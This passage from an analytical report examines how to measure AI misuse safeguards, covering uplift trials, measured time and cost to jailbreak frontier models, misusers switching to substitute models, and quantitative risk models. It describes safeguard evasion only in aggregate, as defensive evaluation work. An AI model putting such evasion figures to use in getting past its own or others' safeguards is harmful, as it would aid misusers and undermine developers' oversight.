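Measures of partial progress favoured the AI group more consistently. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated the AI group's success rate on a typical task at 1.42 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, but a modest benefit seems the most reasonable reading of the whole trial.

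The trial measured how much models help when their safety classifiers are off. A third group, using the same models with the classifiers on, would have shown how much the safeguard reduces that help, but the result would still depend on what else people could use after a refusal. Assuming the 13.5-point gap in growing cells is real, a perfect safeguard would remove all of it if everyone it stopped went back to web searches, but only about 7 points if half of them found an equally good model elsewhere. No one in the trial could switch models this way, because the firewalls blocked other companies' models too.

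### How quickly the results date

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks to examine whether the AI group failed for lack of manual skill or because the models gave bad advice. In the DNA task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right fragments. Only 12 of them (21 percent) finished, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle.

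But many of the 56 had asked for several fragments, only some of which were right. The notebooks show that 27 of the 60 people who requested any materials used a wrong combination in their last try, and another four used the wrong assembly method. That leaves 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of 29 is 41 percent. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so 41 percent could be too high for the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a new trial could well find more uplift.

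Trials of computer-based and written work had already found larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The groups were small. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did the longer tasks.

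The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, those with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with people who had only the internet. For example, if 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, about 54 percent of the AI group would have. Active Site's results suggest that much of such an advantage can disappear when people do the laboratory work itself.

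Results on hacking went out of date even faster. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a trial with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI models, and all participants attempted three simulated attacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports mostly insignificant differences between the two groups. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical experience. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

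RAND published these results on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents built on newer models had solved all of the same challenges, each in under an hour and at a total cost of less than $20. The agents needed only simple instructions and a person to restart them when they got stuck. The retest had no control group, but one was hardly necessary for attacks that people with 2025 models had almost never completed in eight hours.

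On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder test, using a simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures only capability.

A new identity check may not change the chance that an attempt succeeds, but a new model clearly does. A developer that used RAND's 2025 figures in a forecast for 2027 would make a large error even if no misuser changed tactics.

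### The effort needed to defeat a safeguard

Safeguard tests measure how long an attacker needs to get a protected model to help. AISI's experts tested the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. They defeated the first in 10 minutes and the second in just over 7 hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects novices to need far longer.

These times are about the closest thing to a measurement of e, the effort needed to get past the safeguards in the choice model. They are hard to compare directly because the 10-minute test used a weakness that was already public, while the 7-hour test required a new discovery. If someone had published that discovery, the next attacker might have needed only minutes.

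AISI has got past the safeguards on every system it has tested, and the answers it then obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. This supports the choice model's assumption that a safeguard mainly adds effort, and that people who get past it receive almost the full benefit of the AI model. Safeguards outside biology were often much weaker, even on the same system, and those on open-weight models were especially easy to remove. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

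*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to make four newer models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood attempts to break their safeguards, but the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. A misuser who knows this, and whose task any of the four models could help with, can therefore get help for under $300, however well Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are protected.

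Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, it was 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 12 attempts on the first model and 50 on the second. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures, which reduces the number they need, and developers ban accounts that keep trying, which increases it.

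Ordinary users try less hard to get past safeguards. In RAND's trial, half of the people with AI access had at least one request refused, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups. Comparing participants who were refused with those who weren't wouldn't isolate the effect of the safeguards, because refusals weren't assigned at random. The more ambitious participants probably asked for riskier things, so the comparison would mix the effect of refusals with the effect of ambition.

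### From one attempt to total misuse

The total number of successful misuses depends on two things:

successes = number of attempts × chance of success per attempt

When people use several tools, the analyst must repeat this calculation for each tool and add the results. Uplift trials estimate the second factor, and safeguard tests measure an added burden that can affect both factors. Neither kind of study measures the number of attempts, because the experimenter decides who makes one. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, supplied the laboratory and materials, and set the goal. A would-be attacker has to find the money and equipment, and can give up or never start.

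In a hypothetical case, AI help raises an attempt's chance of success from 10 to 15 percent. If 1,000 people would make an attempt either way, successes rise from 100 to 150. But if the prospect of AI help persuades another 1,000 people to try, successes rise to 300. A trial would measure the same 1.5-fold uplift in both cases, even though total successes triple in the second.

The trials provide some evidence that AI help encourages people to start. Hong and colleagues found that more of the AI group began each task. In RAND's trial, novices gained most on the opening questions of each attack, and Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them basic skills, motivation to continue or both. Participants had already agreed to take part, so the trials can't show how many other people AI would prompt to start.

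The limits on time and tools also matter. RAND's participants had eight hours, and Active Site's could use their assigned tools only during sessions. A real group might spend six months on a task or hire somebody who already knows how to do it. Active Site also barred participants from messaging anyone or posting questions online, although asking a stranger on a forum is an obvious thing to do when an AI model refuses to help.

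### When participants affect each other

Active Site had good reason to isolate its participants, because the usual analysis of a trial assumes that one person's result does not depend on which group another person is in. Statisticians call a failure of this assumption *interference*. If someone in the AI group had passed a useful answer to a friend in the internet group, the friend's success would have made AI look less helpful than it was.

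Outside a trial, misusers share what they learn, and the effect of sharing grows with their number. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters use the developer's model, and each has a 1 percent chance per month of discovering a way round a new filter. The developer tests the filter on 20 of them for a month. There is an 82 percent chance that none of the 20 finds a way round it, in which case the filter appears to stop everyone. When the developer introduces it for all 1,000, about ten will find a way round it in the first month. If one of them posts the method on a forum, the other 990 could use it too.

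During RAND's retest, Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had made earlier against the same target, which saved time and money. An evaluator who did not reset the target between runs would overestimate the second model's capabilities.

Interference can distort a trial of an identity check too. Suppose the developer randomly assigns half of its accounts to the check, and each half contains 100 fraudsters who each commit one fraud a month. The check drives 60 fraudsters off their accounts. Of these, 20 give up and 40 borrow or buy accounts in the unchecked half. Total fraud falls from 200 a month to 180, but the developer counts 40 frauds in the checked half and 140 in the other, and may conclude that the check prevents 100 of every 140 frauds.

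The fall of 20 also doesn't show what will happen when every account needs a check. The 40 people who moved will have no unchecked accounts to use with this developer. If they all give up, the check prevents 60 frauds for every 100 fraudsters, and if they all switch to an equally good rival, it prevents 20.

A small trial can also make a safeguard look too weak. If only 5 percent of users need to prove their identity, a few hundred stolen verified accounts may be enough to supply every fraudster in that group. If the requirement applies to everyone, the price of a stolen account may rise from $20 to $100, and some people who bought one during the trial would no longer pay for it.

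Short trials also have a problem with expectations, because people's response to a safeguard depends on how long they think it will last. In the choice model, people waited out the one-month identity check because they knew it would end.

### A staggered rollout

The developer could learn more by introducing the identity check permanently in every country, but in a random order. Suppose it operates in 24 countries and randomly divides them into six groups of four. The first group gets the check in January, and another group gets it every two months until the last group gets it in November.

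In June, the analyst can compare 12 countries that have the check with 12 that don't. A new AI model or a wave of fraud that arrives everywhere in June affects both groups, so it can't be mistaken for an effect of the check. Because a random draw set the order, the developer didn't choose to start with the countries where fraud was rising fastest. Misusers have had five months to adapt in the countries that began in January, but only one month in those that began in May. If the check prevents less in the January group, misusers are probably finding ways round it.

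Countries are better units than single accounts because fraudsters who share a language and a forum will mostly face the same rule. Some will still pretend to be in countries without the check, and the analyst can look for this by testing whether misuse rises in those countries each time another group starts. The developer should announce that the check is permanent, so that nobody plans to wait it out, but could keep the starting dates secret to stop people from stockpiling accounts.

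The developer's own records would still be a poor measure of success. The table gives invented monthly averages per country for June.

| Source of AI help in successful frauds | Countries without the check | Countries with the check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's model | 40 | 10 |
| Other companies' models | 20 | 35 |
| Open-weight models | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 70 | 60 |

The developer sees a fall of 75 percent, but the total falls by only 14 percent. To measure the fall in the total, the developer needs other companies to share counts of the accounts they ban, by country and month. It also needs reports from banks, police and victims, which can record a fraud whichever model the fraudster used, much as the decoy machines recorded attacks from any booter. These reports should cover all fraud, since some people may go back to working without AI. They must also include the fraudster's location,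 because a check in one country may protect victims in another.

As more countries get the check, misusers have fewer places to move to. If total fraud falls only slightly in the early stages and then steeply near the end, much of the fraud displaced early on probably moved to unchecked countries. But after November no unchecked country remains for comparison, so the rollout can't measure how the check performs years later.

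Twenty-four countries is also a small sample. If the monthly total varies between similar countries with a standard deviation of 20, the difference between the two halves has a standard error of about 8. The true fall of 10 would be hard to distinguish from chance in a single month, though combining months and adjusting for each country's earlier level would help. The fall of 30 in the developer's own count would probably be obvious immediately, because those numbers are smaller and likely vary less.

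For the rarest and worst harms, even a perfect rollout would be uninformative. If nobody attempts a biological attack in any of the 24 countries that year, both groups will record zero attacks whether or not the safeguard works. Experimental evidence on such harms has to come from uplift trials and safeguard tests, and the number of attempts has to come from another source.

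## Expert forecasts and quantitative risk models

No record or trial shows how many people will attempt a biological attack next year, so estimates have to rely on expert judgement. In some surveys, experts directly estimate how likely a disaster is with and without certain safeguards. Risk modellers split the question into smaller ones, such as how many people will try and how often they succeed, and combine the answers. Either method can account for misusers adapting to a safeguard, but only if the experts or modellers think to include it.

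### What experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest survey of this kind, reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change under various conditions. The table gives the median expert's answers.

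| Condition | Risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI has enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two sets of safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes two sets of safeguards. The first would require AI companies to keep the parameters of their frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards). Under the second, major economies would require companies that make custom DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Together, the two sets would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the influenza scenario adds to the risk.

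A developer can't credit that reduction to a better filter of its own, because the 0.4 percent figure is for both sets of safeguards together and doesn't show what either would achieve alone. The rule about private parameters would also stop companies from releasing new frontier models with open weights, which removes an obvious substitute. In the earlier choice model, the developer's identity check prevented fewer frauds than the straight line predicted because that substitute was available.

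The screening rules would also be a considerable change. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, screening in the United States was largely voluntary for decades, with no binding way to enforce it, but has recently gained political support.

### A world with a safeguard, and the effect of adding one

An expert asked to suppose that these safeguards are in place can imagine either the kind of world that would have adopted them or the present world with the safeguards added and nothing else changed. Only the second approach estimates the effect of introducing them.

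An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose governments are equally likely to be worried or relaxed about biological attacks. Worried governments also pay for better disease surveillance, so without the safeguards their annual risk is 0.8 percent, compared with 1.7 percent under relaxed governments, for an average of 1.25 percent. The safeguards would halve the risk in either case. Worried governments have a 90 percent chance of adopting them, and relaxed governments 10 percent.

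If an expert learns only that the safeguards are in place, the governments are probably worried, and the risk is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.85, or about 0.45 percent. If the expert learns only that the safeguards are absent, the risk is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1.7, or 1.61 percent. The safeguards cut the risk by half, but comparing the two forecasts suggests a cut of 72 percent, because the difference between them also includes the effect of the surveillance.

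The error could also go the other way. If governments usually adopt screening after someone has nearly succeeded in an attack, then a world with screening is one where people are attempting attacks, and comparing it with a world without screening will understate how well screening works. The survey reduced this problem by specifying how much AI had helped non-experts before asking about safeguards. It couldn't hold constant everything else that tends to accompany a new law, and the median forecast doesn't show how each expert interpreted the question.

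The capability forecasts raise the same difficulty. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model already had by April 2025. A forecaster who expected a match in the 2030s might take an early result as a sign that AI overall was advancing quickly, and also raise their risk estimate because of that. The 1.5 percent estimate would then include much more than the effect of good troubleshooting advice.

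A later survey suggests that experts' forecasts did not rise to 1.5 percent once the condition came true. When Parry and colleagues questioned 77 people after August 2025 about a human-caused outbreak in 2028, the median forecast was again 0.3 percent, even though the survey's definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two panels differed, so this is only weak evidence that conditional forecasts are a poor guide to what experts will believe later.

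### How well forecasters predicted the wet-lab trial

Nobody can score the epidemic forecasts in a reasonable time. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, forecasts of 0.4 percent and 1.25 percent will both look right. The Active Site trial, in which AI models gave novices no clear advantage on the main laboratory outcome, was a rare chance to check the same kind of judgement against a result.

Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each study group would complete all three core tasks.

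| | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work, and their forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, though the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. All three groups expected AI to help, and the overall median forecasts imply that it would slightly more than double the success rate. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how hard the work was for novices. There were too few successes to tell whether they were also wrong about how much AI helps, with four in one of the trial groups and five in the other.

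After seeing the results, 65 of the 77 answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They also gave a median forecast of 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 5 percent of the internet group. A fivefold advantage in the laboratory would therefore raise their forecast to a little more than double the original 0.3 percent, presumably because they think other things also prevent outbreaks, such as a lack of people who want to cause one.

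Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written virology test in one survey, and overestimated how many novices would succeed at laboratory work with its help in the other. A good forecast of capability therefore wouldn't have produced a good forecast of misuse. Neither survey tested whether experts can predict how misusers respond to a new safeguard, which is what the developer needs to know.

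### A model built on evasion time

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could turn a test of its safeguards into an estimate of risk. Their example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The calculation has five steps:

1. Experts estimate *a*, the number of attempts a year, and *D*, the expected damage from each success.
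2. They estimate how long people are willing to work on an attempt. The function f(t) describes how this time varies from person to person.
3. They estimate the chance of success after time t without the AI assistant, p₀(t). Using tests of the assistant's capability, they also estimate the chance with an assistant that has no safeguards, p₁(t).
4. A red team, whose members earn money by getting past the safeguards, tries to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. This gives E(r), the extra time needed to get r requests answered. A second team measures the time that account bans add.
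5. The developer uses E(r) to work out the chance of success with the protected assistant, p₂(t).

If people make Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. With safeguards, they reach the same point E(r) days later:

p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

The expected annual damage in each situation is then

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

with the matching curve in place of p. The assistant's uplift, here measured as the damage it adds, is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant.

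The paper's second equation gives the damage with no assistant, but it uses p₁, the curve for the unprotected assistant, where the paper's definitions call for p₀. This must be a misprint. Anyone who used the printed version would subtract the damage done with an unprotected assistant instead of the damage done with none, and a protected assistant would appear to reduce harm however easily people could get past its safeguards.

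Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, each requiring 60 requests to an AI assistant. Without safeguards, people make two requests a day, so the work takes 30 days. Half of them persist that long, and a fifth of those succeed, so the overall success rate is 10 percent, or 2 successes a year. Safeguards then add half a day per request, which lengthens the work to 60 days. Only a quarter of the people persist that long, and a fifth of those still succeed, so the success rate falls to 5 percent, or 1 success a year.

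If 2 percent would have succeeded without the assistant, that is 0.4 successes, and the protected assistant adds 0.6. Under the misprinted equation, the assistant would seem to prevent one success.

This is a structural model in Koopmans and Haavelmo's sense, and the developer can measure E(r) without waiting for an attack. But it can fail in the way Lucas described, because it holds the number of attempts fixed and assumes that misusers make the same requests in the same order, however long the safeguards delay them. In the model, nobody gives up on the assistant and goes back to a search engine or tries a competitor.

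If the safeguards took years to get past, nobody in the model would succeed, and even the 0.4 successes expected without the assistant would not happen. In the model, releasing the assistant would then make the world safer than never having built it. This result is unrealistic because real misusers would stop asking the assistant long before then.

Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. This helps them show that risk stays below a limit, because a developer that is unsure about the number of attempts can enter a high one. But it doesn't work for estimating what a safeguard achieves, because entering 40 attempts instead of 20 doubles the number of successes that the safeguard appears to prevent.

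They also recommend that the red team keep testing after release, searching the internet and black markets for new tricks as misusers would. The developer would then have a month to respond before the risk passed its limit. Continued testing would detect one kind of adaptation, since E(r) would fall in the tests as misusers found better methods, but it wouldn't reveal a change in the number of attempts.

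In one simulation, somebody publishes a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards, and three months pass before the risk exceeds the limit. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people start attempts. If news of it attracted new misusers, the developer could have less than three months.

### When some misusers move

In the example, the risk model predicts that the safeguards will reduce successes from 2 to 1. Suppose that 8 of the 20 people switch to another AI model because they don't want to spend weeks getting past the safeguards or risk a ban. Each of them has a 4 percent chance of success there, and each of the 12 who stay has a 5 percent chance, so the expected number of successes is 12 × 0.05 + 8 × 0.04 = 0.92.

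That total is slightly better for the developer than the predicted 1. It is very close to the prediction only because the substitute is about as useful as the protected model. The next table shows the totals for different substitute success rates.

| Success rate with the substitute | Successes with the developer's model | Successes with the substitute | Total | Prevented, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
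| 0% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 2% | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 1.24 |
| 4% | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8% | 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.24 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

If the substitute is as good as the developer's model was without safeguards, the developer has prevented only 0.6 of the original 2 successes. It could conclude that it has prevented 1.4, because in every row it finds only 0.6 successes on its own model.

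The total also depends on which people move. The calculation above assumes that the 8 are a random selection. But in the detailed version of the example, only 5 of the 20 people were patient enough to work for 60 days, and they accounted for the entire 1 success that remained. If the 8 who move all come from the other 15, the developer's model still produces 1 success and the substitute adds 0.32, for a total of 1.32 instead of 0.92.

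Assuming a fixed number of attempts becomes less accurate as safeguards get stronger. Suppose the developer improves its filter until only 1 percent of attempts with its AI model succeed. With 20 attempts, the risk model predicts 0.2 successes. If the improvement leads 16 people to switch to the substitute, where 4 percent of attempts succeed, the total is 4 × 0.01 + 16 × 0.04 = 0.68, more than three times the prediction. Almost all of these successes come from the substitute, which the developer's red team never tested.

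### Models of cyberattacks and bioterrorism

Cyberattacks are common enough for modellers to start from data. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model combines four factors: how many attackers there are, how many attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does.

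The models are Bayesian networks, which represent uncertain quantities and how they depend on each other. An attack consists of steps from the ATT&CK catalogue and succeeds only if every necessary step does. If an attack has four necessary steps and each has a 70 percent chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones worked, the attack has a 24 percent chance of succeeding. If AI raises the chance for one step to 90 percent, the chance for the whole attack rises to 31 percent. A computer draws values for all the uncertain quantities many times, which produces a range of estimates for annual damage instead of a single figure.

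Murray and colleagues estimated the risk without AI using case studies and statistics from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, mostly from before attackers used AI widely. An expert reviewed each of the nine models. To estimate how much risk AI adds, they tied the factors to scores on the hacking benchmarks Cybench, which consists of 40 competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

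Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how the factors would change with these scores for one kind of attack, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the full set, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and a human expert looked for implausible answers. The models' probabilities were similar to the humans', but their estimates of the increases in attackers, attacks and damage were often much smaller. The models' estimates also expressed less uncertainty.

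The human experts disagreed far more about those quantities than about probabilities of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The disagreement still means the estimates are least reliable for the factors that depend most on what people decide to do.

AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine risk models, given its capabilities at the time, and no single factor explained most of the increases. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They also assume that attackers have full access to everything the AI model can do, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they use a modified open-weight model. This is a more basic obstacle to using the estimates to evaluate a safeguard, because they describe the risk when safeguards don't work.

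The experts estimated how the number of attackers changes as AI gets better. The same relation may not predict the effect of a developer's identity check, even if the check is modeled as a drop in the capability available to attackers. Someone who took up ransomware because AI made it easy may have learned enough by the time the check is introduced to carry on without help, so the number of attackers could rise with capability without falling again when access gets harder.

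*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) also presents a model in which people can respond to AI. It considers individuals or very small groups who make a virus to start an epidemic. Its six parameters are the number of people with a given level of education, the share who could make the virus, the share the authorities would catch or stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

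Righetti models a case in which AI enables 10 percent more science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Righetti assumes that the share of these graduates who try doubles from 0.03 to 0.06 per million a year. The share stays at 0.3 per million for biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, presumably because they need the help less. The estimated annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, with a 90 percent range from 0.15 to 13 percent. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1 percent without the AI help and 0.6 percent with it.

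The scenario keeps the share of attackers whom the authorities would catch the same, even though it includes AI that helps people avoid detection. A new safeguard might also change that share. If a developer started reporting suspicious conversations to the police, the police might catch more attackers, or careful attackers might use an open-weight model and become harder to find.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, represent access more simply. They estimate the harm that AI adds when anyone can use a model through the developer's service, then multiply it by a fixed number that depends on how else the model might be released. The number is below 1 for restricted access and can exceed 1 for open weights. If it were 0.4 for users with verified identities, an identity check would always cut the added harm by 60 percent, whether or not a rival offered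 a similar model to anyone who asked. Anterola and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and say that this part of their risk model has the weakest evidence.

### Rates of finding a substitute

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* compares policies for releasing an AI model that both attackers and defenders could use. The analysis centres on how quickly each group finds a substitute if the developer restricts access. In the paper's main example, skilled attackers find an adequate substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70 a year, so attackers wait an average of 1/0.95, or about 1.05 years, and defenders wait 1.43 years.

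If the rates are constant, the chance of having a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−rate × t). After one year, this is 61 percent for attackers and 50 percent for defenders, so a restriction still keeps the capability from 39 percent of attackers and half of defenders. Whether the restriction is justified depends on how much harm those attackers would do with the capability and how much those defenders would prevent.

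Commey treats opportunists, who misuse a model only if it is easy, separately from skilled attackers. If a developer publishes a model's parameters with safeguards in place, skilled attackers remove the safeguards and lose nothing. The safeguards still deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse, but they also make defensive work 13 percent less productive. Separating the two groups avoids the choice model's assumption that everyone finds a safeguard equally hard to get past.

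The paper also covers giving selected defenders the model before its public release. They gain a head start only if they deploy protection before the release and before attackers find a substitute. In the main example, defenders deploy protection at a rate of 2.5 a year and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year. If defenders get the model one year early, their chance of a head start is 2.5/3.45 × (1 − e^(−3.45)), or about 70 percent. If attackers found substitutes four times as fast, it would be about 40 percent.

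All these values are illustrative assumptions, and the conclusions depend heavily on them. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values from each of three sets of ranges. Restricted access was the best of the four policies in 8 percent of combinations from the narrowest ranges, 18 percent from the middle ranges and 32 percent from the widest. These percentages are not probabilities, since nobody knows which combinations are realistic.

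The rate of 0.95 also looks like the sort of parameter Lucas warned about. Commey includes an equation in which attackers put in more effort when access is worth more to them, and find substitutes faster as a result. Commey then takes the resulting rates as given when comparing policies. But a strict new safeguard on a popular model gives more people a reason to look for an alternative and to share what they find. If this raised the attackers' rate from 0.95 to 1.5, the share with a substitute after a year would rise from 61 to 78 percent.

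The rate is hard to measure. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Commey warns that an attacker may need more or less time than this lag. The developer of Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors, which an ordinary criminal can't easily do. But an attacker may get access sooner through a stolen account. The paper lists the time skilled attackers actually need as one of six quantities that nobody has measured.

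### What each model keeps constant

A risk model can predict the effect of a safeguard only if the quantities it holds constant don't change when the safeguard is introduced. The table compares the five models on this point.

| Model | What can change | What stays constant | Basis for the constant values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Time needed to get past safeguards | Attempts, patience, requests, damage per success | Expert judgement, with a recommendation to err on the high side |
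| Murray and colleagues | All four factors, as benchmark scores rise | Attackers' full access to the AI model, and the relation between scores and factors | Nine experts for one kind of attack, mostly language models for the rest |
| Righetti | Shares who can make a virus and who try | Share caught, chance of an epidemic, deaths | Case studies, comparisons with other fields, interviews and a survey |
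| Anterola and colleagues | Kind of release | Multiplier for each kind of release, damage per success | The modellers' own choices |
| *Who Does Withholding Delay?* | Release policy | Rates of finding substitutes, share of opportunists deterred | Illustrative values |

Some constants are much safer to hold fixed than others. An identity check on an AI service has no obvious way to change how many people die once an epidemic has begun, but it could easily change how many people use the service, how long they persist and where else they look for help. The values of these last three quantities come from judgement, and so does the claim that the check won't change them.

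Even the average damage per success, a parameter in nearly all these models, can change simply because a safeguard stops some people and not others. Suppose a developer's AI model contributes to 90 small frauds of $1,000 each and 10 large ones of $100,000 each. The total is $1.09 million, or an average of $10,900 per fraud. An identity check stops 80 of the small frauds and none of the large ones. A risk model that holds damage per success constant predicts that the total will fall by 80 percent, to $218,000, but it falls by about 7 percent, to $1.01 million.

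Here the average changed because the safeguard altered the mix of the two groups, although no individual fraudster changed how much they steal. Separating opportunists from skilled attackers, as Commey does, would avoid this error if the modeller also assigned the two groups different amounts of damage.

### Guesses compared with a simple trend

These models rely on so much guesswork that they may forecast no better than a trend line fitted to past incidents. The large structural models that economists built in the 1950s and 1960s often did worse than simple forecasting methods, even with far better data. A developer might also trust a model with ten invented parameters more than is justified.

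For a small change to an existing safeguard, a forecast that ignores the change is probably more accurate than one that tries to model it. An estimate of an effect improves a forecast only if its error is smaller than the effect. Suppose a filter update would prevent 2 of 100 frauds a month, but an analyst with a detailed model estimates 15. Ignoring the update produces an error of 2 frauds a month, while using the estimate produces an error of 13.

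A large change can justify much rougher guesses. In the example with 20 attempts, suppose the developer's tests show that its safeguards cut the success rate on its own model from 10 to 5 percent. The developer guesses that anywhere from 0 to 16 people will switch to a substitute model, and that their success rate there will be between 1 and 8 percent. The expected number of successes could then be anywhere from 0.36 to 1.48. If the true figure is 0.92, even the worst of these guesses is off by only 0.56, while assuming that the old level of 2 will continue is off by 1.08.

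That result depends on tests that measure the 5 percent well. Without them, the range could include 2, and the developer wouldn't know whether the safeguard had any effect. The result also assumes that the guessed ranges contain the true values, and the wet-lab trial showed how easily expert forecasters can get such things wrong.

Subtracting an expected effect from the trend line still requires guesswork. If the developer subtracts every fraud that the identity check blocks, it is assuming that nobody finds another way to commit them. Subtracting nothing means assuming either that the check does nothing or that everyone finds an equally good alternative. A structural model still relies on such assumptions, but it makes them explicit, so critics can try other values.

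A developer can also combine the trend with the model. Suppose attempts have been growing by half each year, so that without safeguards the 2 successes would become 3. Clymer and colleagues' model would leave out this growth because it holds attempts constant at 20. The developer can take the 3 from the trend and multiply it by the model's proportional effect, 0.92/2 = 0.46, to get a forecast of 1.38 successes. This assumes that the new attempters resemble the old ones and that the same share of them will move.

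Engineered epidemics have no useful trend for comparison, because extrapolating from years of zero incidents predicts zero whatever AI can do, but fraud is common enough that a developer can test the structural model against the trend directly. Before the identity check begins, the developer could write down what each method predicts for the first three months, including how many accounts will leave and how many frauds banks will report. If the structural model predicts that two fifths of the fraudsters will move elsewhere, and banks then see almost no fall in fraud, the developer will know within those three months that this estimate was too low.
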